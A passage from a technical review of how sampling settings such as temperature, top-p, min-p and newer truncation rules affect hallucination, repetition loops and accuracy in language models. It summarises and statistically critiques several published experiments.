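With $p=0.9$, $\lambda=0.9$ and $\omega=0.3$, the threshold starts at 0.90, falls to 0.81 and 0.73 over the next two tokens, and reaches 0.3 at the twelfth. At 0.3, top-p keeps only the most likely token if its probability is at least 0.3, so decoding is close to greedy by the end of a long sentence. If the name of Australia's capital came that late, the model would always choose Sydney, which has a probability of 0.50.

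The researchers added the parts one at a time to the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They measured diversity as the share of distinct four-token sequences across ten continuations of a prompt. Greedy decoding produces the same text ten times, so its diversity can't be much above 0.1.

| Decoder | Error | Repetition | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| With decay, λ=0.9 | 41.1% | 30.7% | 0.43 |
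| With decay and reset | 41.5% | 10.3% | 0.52 |
| With decay, reset and lower bound 0.3 | 42.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |
| With decay, reset and lower bound 0.7 | 46.2% | 1.2% | 0.78 |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |

The reset step also provides the best available evidence on whether loops artificially lower the measured error. It cut repetition by two-thirds and raised the error by only 0.4 points. With a faster decay ($\lambda=0.5$), it cut repetition from 33.1% to 17.8%, and the error fell slightly. These results suggest that most of greedy decoding's advantage on this test is real, although the repetition metric only detects loops at the end of a text and would miss a model that keeps restating one fact in new words.

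Lee and colleagues also tried ordinary top-p with constant thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, and factual-nucleus sampling had a lower error at the same level of diversity. That supports their guess about late tokens, though the rule is rough. English sentences often begin with a name, where the method allows the most randomness, and a full stop after "Dr." could reset the threshold just before a surname.

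Further training reduced the error more than changing the decoding method did. The team trained the same model further on Wikipedia, putting the article's title before each sentence and computing the loss only on the second half of the sentence. This lowered the error under plain top-p 0.9 from 52.4% to 31.6%, about twice the reduction from factual-nucleus sampling with a lower bound of 0.3.

Later methods use entropy instead of position in the sentence to decide how randomly to sample. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Greedy-nucleus sampling picks the most likely token when entropy is below a chosen threshold and uses top-p when it is above. This prevents the model from picking unlikely tokens when entropy is low, but top-p already keeps few tokens in those cases. The method still samples when entropy is high, which is when the model is most likely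 to make up a name.

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *REAL Sampling*, take nearly the opposite approach and reduce randomness where the model is more uncertain than it should be. They point out that entropy can be high because the model doesn't know a fact, such as who wrote a film's screenplay, or because it is starting a new sentence that could reasonably begin in hundreds of ways. Only the first case requires caution, but the two distributions can look alike.

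To separate them, Chang and colleagues use the fact that larger models tend to have lower entropy. If entropy at some point in a text keeps falling as models grow, the uncertainty there is mostly ignorance. If it stays level, the text really is open at that point. They trained a small model, with 70 million parameters, to predict this curve from the text so far and extend it to an imaginary model of infinite size. The residual entropy $r$ is the predicted entropy of the model in use minus that limit, and it sets the top-p threshold:

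$$p = e^{-r/c}$$

The user picks the constant $c$. With $c=1$, a residual of 0 gives a threshold of 1, a residual of 0.5 gives 0.61, and a residual of 2 gives 0.14. The small model can learn that uncertainty should be low inside a name and high at the start of a clause, though it lacks facts such as how many screenwriters a particular film had.

On FactualityPrompts, REAL sampling gave Pythia 6.9B, an open base model, better factual scores than top-p at the same diversity. A version that used the model's raw entropy to lower the threshold did worse, which supports the idea that the cause of the entropy matters. The human evaluation was less decisive. Crowd workers compared continuations of 100 prompts and rated REAL sampling more factual in 26% and top-p in 20.5%, with ties in the rest. Chang and colleagues don't mark the difference as statistically significant. The gap was wider, 35.5% to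 21.5%, when they combined REAL sampling with contrastive decoding, which favors tokens that a large model rates more highly than a small one does. Contrastive decoding without REAL sampling also beat top-p, by 31% to 19.5%.

The paper also proves that its threshold stays within an ideal limit, but the proof assumes that the model's top tokens are correct, so it doesn't cover cases where the top answer is wrong, as in the Sydney example.

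### Lists of facts

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) measured invention and repetition separately. They wrote 95 questions that ask for a list, such as the colors in the Olympic rings, and prompted models for 25 items, although no question had more than 15 correct answers. They classified each item as correct, invented or a repeat. Only an item's first appearance can count as correct or invented, so repeating it doesn't raise either count.

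Under greedy decoding, the models usually gave correct items first, then invented ones, and then repeated themselves. Raising the temperature of Pythia-12B reduced the repeats but increased the invented items. The researchers averaged five outputs per question at each temperature. They saw the same trend in other models and with top-p. Users may not welcome this change, because invented items are harder to spot than repeats.

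Higher temperatures also reduced the number of correct items. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that sampling misses correct facts in which the model has little confidence. If the first token of a fact has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, while sampling at $T=1$ misses it about half the time. Because repeated items get no credit here, the drop is good evidence that randomness can keep a base model from stating facts it has learned.

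The test is harsher than normal use because requiring 25 items forces a model to continue after it has run out of facts. The results are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Even when the researchers told instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and then stop, nearly all of the models invented more.

### Multiple choice and short answers

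In the best-known null result, Renze and Guven found that temperature did not significantly change any model's accuracy on a 100-question multiple-choice exam covering science, law, medicine and other subjects. They tested nine models, three of them open-weight (Command R+ and two sizes of Llama 2), with ten attempts per question at each temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The models reasoned in writing before choosing an option. Only GPT-3.5 took a larger exam of 1,000 questions, and its accuracy also showed no significant change overall.

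Their Kruskal-Wallis test was weak for this purpose because it compares independent groups, whereas each temperature used the same questions. Some questions are much harder than others, and the test treats that variation as noise, so it could miss a shift of several points. The results show signs of this mismatch. Seven of the nine p-values were above 0.95, which would be extremely unlikely with independent groups even if temperature had no effect. One of the other two was for Llama 2 7B, which did no better than guessing and gave 39% of its answers in the wrong format.

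On the law school reasoning and SAT mathematics questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy on individual questions did differ significantly between temperatures, but its average accuracy stayed about the same. At $T=0$, the model got a question right either every time or never, while at higher temperatures the results were mixed. As in the earlier example of 100 questions, gains on some questions offset losses on others.

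*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) gives stronger evidence for current open-weight models. The team collected 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. They ran four models at $T=0$ and $T=1$ with everything else unchanged. Recall was complete if a model gave every documented answer and nothing false, and failed if it gave none of them or added a wrong one.

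| Model | Complete, T=0 | Complete, T=1 | Failed, T=0 | Failed, T=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.9% | 20.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.8% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.3% | 11.8% | 30.4% | 29.5% |

Complete recall changed by less than half a point in every model. Pan and colleagues compared the two temperatures question by question, which avoids the weakness in Renze and Guven's test, and still found no significant change.

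Two details limit what this result shows about hallucination. The prompt told models to admit when they didn't know, but both "I don't know" and an invented date count as failed recall. A model could therefore replace one with the other without changing the total. The team's standard settings for Qwen and Gemma also include top-p at 0.95 and a top-k limit, so $T=1$ did not expose those models to the full tail of unlikely tokens. GPT-OSS ran with top-p at 1.0, which removes nothing, and its complete recall was just as stable.

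Cacioli (2026) tested a wider range of temperatures in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, asking two instruction-tuned models and one base model 5,000 short-answer questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions. All three models were less accurate at high temperatures on both sets. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3-8B fell from 59.2% at $T=0.1$ to 33.6% at $T=2$.

The size of that drop is uncertain. In a check of 1,200 judgments, the scoring software missed 30.1% of the correct answers, mostly because its list of accepted spellings was incomplete or the model was wordy. If answers ramble more at higher temperatures, the software will miss more of the correct ones. Cacioli argues that the misses affect every temperature equally because the same questions produce the same wordy answers, but temperature changes the wording. The methods section also gives no top-k or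 top-p settings. The experiment ran on llama.cpp, so default truncation could have raised accuracy at $T=2$.

Instructions may matter more than temperature for questions where the popular answer is a misconception. *Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination* (Kabakuş, 2026) tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of such questions. The system instruction had a significant effect on the scores, while temperature had a comparatively minor one. A small temperature effect is plausible because lowering the temperature can't help when the misconception is the model's most likely answer. But the scores measure similarity to a reference answer, and the best average for word overlap was only 0.19 out of 1, so they are weak evidence of how many answers were true.

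### The temperature at which an answer breaks

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, tested how well models keep giving correct answers as temperature rises. For each of five models and three sets of questions, they collected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at $T=0$. They then asked each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2, limiting answers to five tokens.

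The breaking temperature $t_b$ is the first temperature at which fewer than half of the ten answers are right. The researchers combine it with $H$, the average entropy of the answer's tokens at the start, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$f = (1-H)^d\,(t_b+1) - \frac{H}{t_b+1}, \qquad \text{FRS} = \frac{f+1}{f+2}$$

FRS stands for Factual Robustness Score, and $d$ sets how heavily the score penalizes initial uncertainty. With $d=1$, an answer with an entropy of 0.1 that breaks at $T=1.2$ has $f=1.93$ and a score of 0.75. An answer that hasn't broken by $T=2$ automatically gets a score of 1.

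| Model | Average score, d=1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.761 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.812 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.855 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.923 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.935 |

Even an answer with no initial uncertainty gets only 0.8 if it breaks at $T=2$, so no answer can score between 0.8 and 1. Qwen-2.5-14B's average of 0.935 is therefore possible only if at least two-thirds of its answers never broke. This means that most of the short facts the model got right at $T=0$ still came out right at least half the time at every temperature up to 2.

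Accuracy fell as temperature rose for every model, and the Llama models did worst, with drops of more than 60%. Size didn't fully predict robustness, since the smaller Qwen model beat the larger Llama one. Initial entropy predicted the breaking temperature only loosely, with an average correlation of −0.48. Numbers and places held up best at high temperatures, and people's names held up worst. Fastowski and colleagues suggest this is because a year takes fewer tokens than a name, leaving fewer chances to sample a wrong token.

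They contrast their results with Renze and Guven's, but the two studies measured different things. If a test includes only questions that a model gets right at $T=0$, accuracy starts at 100% and raising the temperature can only lower it. This selection leaves out every question that greedy decoding gets wrong and sampling sometimes gets right. In the earlier example with 40 easy questions and 60 hard ones, testing only the 40 that greedy decoding got right would show accuracy falling from 100% to 70% at $T=1$, even though the model's accuracy on all 100 hadn't changed.

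### Why the sweeps disagree

One of these conflicts comes from selection, and another comes partly from the range of temperatures tested. In Renze and Guven's data, GPT-3.5 was stable up to $T=1$, then became incoherent and reached zero accuracy at around $T=1.6$. A sweep that stops at 1 and one that continues to 2 can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Models also differ in where the decline begins. Between $T=0.7$ and $T=1.3$, six of the thirteen open-weight models La Rosa tested lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost 10 at most.

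Many sweeps below $T=1$ find little change in accuracy because sampling rarely produces an answer other than the greedy one. If the two differ in 5% of draws on average, switching between greedy decoding and sampling can change overall accuracy by at most 5 points. In practice the net change is smaller, because some differences help and others hurt. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one short answer for almost every question, its answers will barely change at any temperature up to 1, whether they are right or wrong.

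This probably accounts for much of the difference between base models and the assistants made from them. At ordinary settings, randomness did the clearest harm in the experiments on base models by Lee and colleagues and by Ivgi and colleagues. The stable results come from models with post-training, the additional training that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training may concentrate probability on fewer answers. But the models with stable results were also mostly newer and often larger, and they reasoned before answering, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of post-training.

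Length alone is a poor explanation. Renze and Guven's models wrote out their reasoning and Pan and colleagues' models had room for more than 32,000 tokens, yet neither group found a significant change in average accuracy. A model reasoning toward the answer to a fixed question can recover from a bad token, and many different texts can lead to the same option or date. In a free continuation, which has no fixed answer to reach, a wrong name counts as an error whatever follows.

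In free writing, the decoding method also affects what the model writes about. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the prompt was about a symptom of lung cancer. Greedy decoding continued with a stock sentence about how many people the American Cancer Society expects to be diagnosed, while top-p continued with oxygen masks as a treatment. Because the claims differ, the comparison partly measures which topics the model is less likely to get wrong. A trivia question fixes the topic, so it better tests whether temperature changes a model's ability to recall a particular fact. Free writing is closer to what happens when someone asks for an article or a biography.

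Some conversational benchmarks resemble these tests but don't rely on memory. For *HalluDial*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave five models a passage of relevant knowledge and the conversation so far, then sampled one reply from each at $T=1$. GPT-4 marked 21,706 of the 91,785 replies, or 24%, as containing a hallucination. Because the passage supplied the relevant facts, missing knowledge is a much less likely cause of these errors.

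## Experiments on questions answered from supplied documents

Roig tested 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, measuring how often they misread a supplied text or answered questions that the text doesn't address. The published numbers don't support Roig's conclusion that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, which would overturn the usual advice for factual work.

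### Documents generated from a database

Roig's *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) introduced a test that generates its documents from a database, whereas most tests of document reading start with real documents and pay people to write questions and answers about them. A program first fills the database with invented people, properties and companies, along with the relationships between them. Templates then turn the records into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. All three kinds of document draw on the same pool of names, so an agent who closes a lease can also be the author of a field report and the subject of an evaluation, as in a real company's files. The templates vary the tone, the order of sections and the standard wording without using a language model.

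The database also supplies the questions and the answer key:

- Single-document questions ask for a fact in one document, such as the monthly rent on a lease. Roig calls a model's accuracy on these its grounding.
- Aggregation questions combine several documents, for example by asking how many leases a landlord has.
- Probe questions have no answer in the documents. Some ask about a person or company whose name comes from an unused part of the pool, so it looks as plausible as the others but appears nowhere. Others ask about a missing detail, such as the pet deposit on a lease with no pet clause. The only right answer is "Unknown" or "N/A", so these questions give the fabrication rate.

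Roig ran each model eight times at each temperature. All 35 models received about 32,000 tokens of documents (32K), 26 also received 128K, and 11 received 200K. In the earlier version of the test, those lengths corresponded to 110, 369 and 637 documents.

The study used template documents, which are tidier than most real files, and Roig notes that nobody had replicated its results with a different test. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses and so has a commercial interest in how they choose and configure models.

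### Accuracy changes little

Roig ran some models on more than one type of hardware and counted each combination of model, context length and hardware separately, for a total of 90. The four temperatures were compared within each combination to find which gave the best score.

| Measure | T=0 best | One of the other three best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Aggregation | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
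| Grounding | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Fabrication (lowest rate) | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

Greedy decoding gave the best overall accuracy more often than the other three settings combined, but the differences were mostly small. At 32K, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst models was over 70 points. At 200K, most of the temperature gaps were below 2 points.

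Roig later describes the 2 points as the median advantage of $T=0$ over the other temperatures, which overstates that advantage. The 2 points are the gap between the best and worst settings, and in 40% of the combinations the best setting wasn't $T=0$. Noise in the four averages would also produce some gap even if temperature had no effect.

A few models were much more sensitive to temperature. Llama 3.2 3B scored 42.7% at its best temperature and 33.9% at $T=1$. Aggregation scores varied most, by 10.6 points for Qwen 2.5 32B at 32K and 11.9 points for GLM 4.6 at 128K. Counting leases across many documents takes more steps than copying a rent figure, so there are more places where a different token can change the result.

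### Whether higher temperatures reduce fabrication

The claim that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models rests on the last row of the table, where they had the lowest rate in 48 of 90 combinations. But that count combines three higher settings and compares them with $T=0$ alone. If temperature had no effect, each of the four settings would have the lowest rate about a quarter of the time, so $T=0$ would have it in 22 or 23 combinations rather than the 42 observed.

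The 90 combinations aren't independent. They come from only 35 models, and because there are only 72 pairs of model and context length, at least 18 combinations repeat a pair on different hardware. If all 90 were independent, chance would produce a share as high as 47% less than once in 100,000 tries. If only the 35 models are treated as independent, it would still do so less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker still if models from the same developer respond to temperature in similar ways.

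This result also doesn't prove that $T=0$ is better for most models. If fabrication rose steadily with temperature in half of the models and fell steadily in the other half, $T=0$ would produce the least fabrication in half of them and $T=1$ in the rest, which also fits a figure of 47%. That mixture is plausible because lowering the temperature can either suppress invented answers or make the model repeat one consistently, depending on how it distributes probability among possible answers.

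Roig's table doesn't compare $T=0$ with each other temperature separately or show how the 48 wins divide among the other temperatures, so we can't tell which of these possibilities is right. Greedy decoding ($T=0$) was probably still the most frequent winner, because another temperature would need 43 of those 48 wins to beat it.

Roig's other tables show that choosing settings for overall accuracy instead of low fabrication usually made little difference to the fabrication rate. They compare each model's rate at 32K under the settings that gave the best overall accuracy and those that gave the least fabrication. The median difference is 0.2 percentage points, and only 7 of the 35 models differ by 1 point or more. The largest difference is for Llama 3.1 70B, which fabricated 53.0% of the time with the most accurate settings and 49.5% with the least-fabrication settings. These differences include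 any effect of switching hardware, so temperature alone may account for less. For comparison, two servers with the same hardware gave fabrication rates 2.4 points apart for one model at $T=0$.

Roig reports that DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated more often at the highest temperature than at $T=0$. The rate rose from 6.4% to 8.4% at 32K on one type of hardware, and from 7.7% to 9.8% at 128K on another.

### Finding facts and declining to invent them

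Fabrication varied far more between models than between temperatures, and a model's skill at reading was a poor guide to it. These are results at 32K, with each score taken at its own best temperature and hardware:

| Model | Grounding | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% |

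GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts that the documents contained. When the documents didn't contain the answer, Llama made one up about half the time and GLM about one time in thirty. A test with only answerable questions would not reveal this difference. The median model made up answers to roughly a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Llama 3.1 fabricated 40.0% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 49.5% with 70 billion and 26.5% with 405 billion. Roig suggests that developers of the better models trained them to decline such questions. This is likely, but the experiment didn't test it.

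Fabrication also tended to rise with the length of the documents, possibly because a larger collection contains more names and details that resemble the missing one. GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose from 7.0% at 32K to 13.8% at 128K and 69.5% at 200K, even at the settings where it fabricated least. Qwen3 Next 80B's rate rose only from 7.0% to 10.3% over the same range, and a few weak models fabricated less at 128K than at 32K.

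### Endless loops at temperature zero

Temperature had a much clearer effect on loops, which Roig detected by counting the responses that reached the output limit. In the earlier study, this limit was at least 25,000 tokens. Few answers to questions about rents and leases would get that long by any other route. Loops were rare at 32K but common in some models with longer documents:

| Model and context | T=0 | T=0.4 | T=0.7 | T=1.0 |
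|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128K | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B, 200K | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Granite 4.0 Tiny, 128K | 5.07% | 4.02% | 2.21% | 0.33% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200K | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6, 200K | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200K | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

In 8 of the 10 cases that Roig lists, the rate of loops fell at every step up in temperature. The paper's headline figure, that loops can be 48 times as common at $T=0$ as at $T=1$, comes from GLM 4.7 and is so large because that model's rate at $T=1$ was close to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, loops were only 7 times as common at $T=0$, but raising the temperature led to 12 fewer loops per 100 responses, compared with 2 or 3 fewer for GLM 4.7.

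Greedy decoding can't leave the self-reinforcing loops that Holtzman and colleagues described, because it never picks a less probable token. Sampling sometimes picks one, which can end the loop. Suppose at $T=1$ each token in a loop has a probability of 99.9%, and a single alternative token that would end the loop has the other 0.1%. If those probabilities stay the same at every step, the chance of still being in the loop after $n$ tokens is $(1-q)^n$, where $q$ is the alternative's probability at the temperature in use.

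| Temperature | Chance of leaving at each token | Still looping after 25,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.005% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0.000003% | 99.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

In this example, a temperature of 0.4 is almost as bad as 0. Real loops vary in strength, and a higher temperature can also stop one from starting, so the measured rates fall more gradually, though they show some of the same pattern. For GLM 4.6 at 200K, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.4 removed less than a fifth of the loops, while raising it to 1.0 removed 97%. Roig recommends 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise, but on this evidence 0.4 does little to prevent loops in several of the affected models.

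Roig attributes the effect of context length to long inputs giving repetitive patterns more chances to form and reinforce themselves. The kind of question probably matters too. In the earlier study, loops occurred mainly on aggregation questions. At 200K, GLM 4.6 looped on 11.6% of these but on only 4.4% of all questions. To add up rents or count reports, a model may list the relevant documents one after another, and a larger collection makes the list longer. Because the documents come from templates, the lines look much alike, so the list is already close to a loop. If that is the cause, loops may be less common with more varied documents. Loops also can't have distorted the fabrication rates much, because probe questions rarely caused them.

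Raising the temperature can prevent loops but still lower accuracy. In the same study, Roig reran GLM 4.6 at 200K with a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.4. Loops fell from 184 to 4 out of 4,200 responses, but accuracy dropped from 37% to 27%. The change prevented at most 180 loops, while the number of right answers fell by about 420, so the extra randomness must have led to wrong answers in many responses that would not have looped anyway. A penalty on repeated tokens might stop loops without lowering accuracy, but Roig left it for future work.

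Lower temperatures may also cause "looping or degraded performance" in Gemini 3, a closed model, according to Google documentation quoted in *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination in multi-turn conversations. Google therefore advises users to keep the temperature at 1.0. The benchmark's own test found that temperature had a negligible effect on hallucination rates.

### Other sweeps

A typical business system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and puts only those in the prompt. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built such a system to answer students' questions about postponing exams. They tested Llama 3.2 3B on 43 questions at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, with three runs at each. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for being supported by the documents stayed between 1.56 and 1.64,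 and the average score for correctness stayed between 1.30 and 1.37. Neither score showed a trend as temperature increased.

The same model, Llama 3.2 3B, lost almost 9 points at $T=1$ in Roig's test. The amount of text may explain the difference. Farinas and colleagues gave the model six passages of about 1,500 characters each, a small fraction of Roig's shortest context, and few of their questions required adding up facts from many documents. Their test is also less sensitive, because a real change of 0.08, about the variation they found across temperatures, would be hard to detect with 43 questions. They treat that variation as a measure of random noise, which assumes that temperature has no effect.

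Some systems let the model decide whether to search for documents, and that decision can be unstable too. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested this on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The decision flipped often at every temperature, including 0, so random sampling wasn't the main cause. When the model wrongly decides not to search, it answers from memory, and the earlier results on memory apply.

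*Grounded Optimization* (2026) provides mixed evidence for Roig's claim about fabrication. It had a closed model, GPT-4.1-nano, rewrite personal documents and counted the hallucinations that software detected. Without safeguards, the average fell from 2.48 per document at $T=0$ to 1.80 at $T=1$, which is consistent with Roig's claim. With the full set of safeguards, it rose from 0.12 to 0.24. The totals imply only 25 documents at each temperature, and the standard deviation was larger than the average in every case.

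Results for summaries are less uniform. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared summaries by people with those of five models at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. The human summaries won on faithfulness 68% to 74% of the time across the prompts and temperatures tested. The human lead was stable, but a win rate against people is poorly suited to detecting small changes in the models. *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (2025) found no statistically significant difference among 11 decoding methods in the ROUGE scores of summaries. ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference summary, so it can miss a false statement that uses the reference's words.

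Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether summaries of scientific papers stated broader conclusions than the originals, for instance by saying that a treatment "is associated" with fewer cancers when the paper said it "was associated" with fewer cancers in one group of patients. They report that such broad conclusions were 76% less likely at $T=0$ than at $T=0.7$. This figure comes from a logistic regression, so it refers to odds. If 60% of summaries overgeneralized at 0.7, the same reduction in odds would leave 26% at 0. The results they list for Llama models are all at 0.7, so the effect may come entirely from closed models.

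One open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, did show a similar trend in *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025). When it described molecules from their text notation, factual consistency fell as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. The notation specifies a molecule's structure but not its uses or effects, so the model had to supply much of the description from memory. The task is therefore closer to the free writing that Lee and colleagues studied, where randomness also increased errors, than to looking up a rent in a lease.

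For summaries, checking faithfulness directly can work better than adjusting the randomness. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) compared greedy decoding, beam search and top-p on two sets of news articles. It then added two methods that use faithfulness scores, one to rank finished candidate summaries and the other to look ahead while the summary is being written. Both produced more faithful summaries than the ordinary decoders on four automatic measures, and human evaluation confirmed the improvement.

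## Experiments comparing top-k, top-p and newer truncation rules

Most of the experiments so far varied the temperature and left truncation off or at one setting. Others compared truncation rules with each other, and several papers that introduce a new rule report large gains in accuracy. Nearly all of those gains occur at temperatures above 1. At ordinary settings, the choice of rule usually makes little difference.

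### Which rules depend on temperature

Top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, and so does a newer rule, top-nσ, which keeps every token whose logit is within $n$ standard deviations of the largest:

$$z_i \ge z_{\max} - n\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logits across the whole vocabulary. *Top-nσ* (2024) proves that the same tokens pass at any temperature, because temperature divides every term by $T$.

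Min-p looks similar when written in terms of logits. If the decoder applies temperature first, the condition $p_i \ge m\,p_{\max}$ becomes

$$z_i \ge z_{\max} - T\ln(1/m)$$

When temperature is applied before min-p, the permitted gap between a token's logit and the highest logit grows in proportion to the temperature $T$. Min-p at 0.1 therefore keeps the same tokens at $T=2$ as min-p at 0.01 keeps at $T=1$. If min-p is applied first, temperature doesn't affect which tokens are kept.

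This table uses the Australian example to show how the rules differ, with temperature applied first. It includes two recent rules, p-less and Min-k, whose formulas come later in this section.

| Rule | Kept at T=1 | Kept at T=2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k 2 | Sydney, Canberra | Sydney, Canberra |
| Top-nσ, n=1 | Sydney, Canberra | Sydney, Canberra |
| Min-k | Sydney, Canberra | Sydney, Canberra |
| Top-p 0.8 | Sydney, Canberra | Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne |
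| Min-p 0.15 | Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne | all four |
| p-less | Sydney | Sydney, Canberra |

In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens that each rule kept while ten open-weight models wrote long texts. When the temperature was raised from $T=1$ to $T=2$, the median number of tokens kept rose from 2 to about 90,000 for top-p at 0.9, from 1 to 21 for p-less, and from 1 to 14 for min-p at 0.1. It stayed at 1 for top-nσ and at about 50 for top-k with $k=50$.

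The order of temperature scaling and truncation therefore matters for p-less as well as for top-p and min-p. Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first, whereas llama.cpp truncates first by default. In the min-p paper's example sentence about rainbows, min-p at 0.1 and $T=3$ outputs "sunlight" 19% of the time when temperature is applied first. Truncating first would leave "light" as the only token.

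### Thirteen models at ordinary temperatures

The first papers on min-p and top-nσ reported their gains at temperatures of 1.5 to 3, but deployed systems mostly default to temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0. La Rosa tested whether truncation also helps at those defaults. Thirteen instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters generated reasoning and then an answer to questions from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Ten of the models also ran with greedy decoding, top-p at 0.95, top-k with $k=40$, min-p at 0.05 and top-nσ with $n=1$. The prompts, questions, length limits and grading software were the same throughout.

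Without truncation, the six fragile models lost at least 17 points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from $T=0.7$ to $T=1.3$, while the seven robust models lost at most 10. Llama-3.1-8B lost the most, falling from 48% to 10%, and Qwen3-4B lost nothing. On GSM8K, where the answers are about half as long, only Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B lost more than 12 points.

Post-training affects the size of the drop. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model but differ in post-training, and Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro, half as many as Llama.

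Accuracy on MMLU-Pro dropped because the text became incoherent. In the six fragile models, the share of responses that reached the length limit or contained no gradable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share that finished with a wrong answer fell or stayed level. La Rosa also had Claude Fable 5.1 classify a sample of responses with their source model and temperature hidden. Among the sampled Llama-3.1-8B responses that hit the limit, all eight at $T=1.3$ had degenerated into nonsense, while all eight at $T=0.7$ were coherent reasoning cut off by the limit.

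Among the answers that did finish, accuracy fell for some models but not all. At $T=1.3$, Llama-3.1-8B's finished answers on MMLU-Pro were right 79% of the time, the same as with greedy decoding on the same questions, although only 19 of its 150 attempts finished in the required format. Hermes-3's finished answers scored 16 points below greedy decoding, compared with 4 points below at $T=0.7$. For Mistral-7B, one of the seven robust models, the gap grew from 5 points to 21. These figures come from small samples and have no confidence intervals, but they suggest that higher temperatures can make some models give more false answers as well as more gibberish.

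Truncation recovered most of what the fragile models had lost. These are the MMLU-Pro scores of the four that ran with every rule:

| Decoder | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Hermes-3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T=0.7, no truncation | 47.8% | 60.0% | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| T=1.3, no truncation | 7.0% | 38.0% | 26.0% | 26.7% |
| T=1.3, then top-p | 16.0% | 53.3% | 38.7% | 36.7% |
| T=1.3, then top-k | 26.8% | 53.3% | 34.7% | 37.3% |
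| T=1.3, then min-p | 39.5% | 55.3% | 46.0% | 42.7% |
| T=1.3, then top-nσ | 48.8% | 59.3% | 38.7% | 40.0% |
| Top-p, then T=1.3 | 37.5% | 54.0% | 43.3% | 44.7% |
| Min-p, then T=1.3 | 43.5% | 57.3% | 44.0% | 40.0% |

The Llama figures average four versions of the model with weights stored at different precisions. For Llama, top-p recovered 9 points when temperature was applied before truncation and 30 when it was applied after, so the order mattered more than the choice between top-p and top-k. For the other three models, the differences between rules are too small to rank the rules with 50 questions.

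None of the rules helped the robust models at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. Across 96 comparisons with plain sampling, the largest gain was 3.3 points, which chance can easily produce. For example, min-p before temperature and min-p after it are the same decoder at $T=1$, because dividing the logits by 1 changes nothing, yet Mistral-7B scored 32.0% on GSM8K with one and 28.3% with the other.

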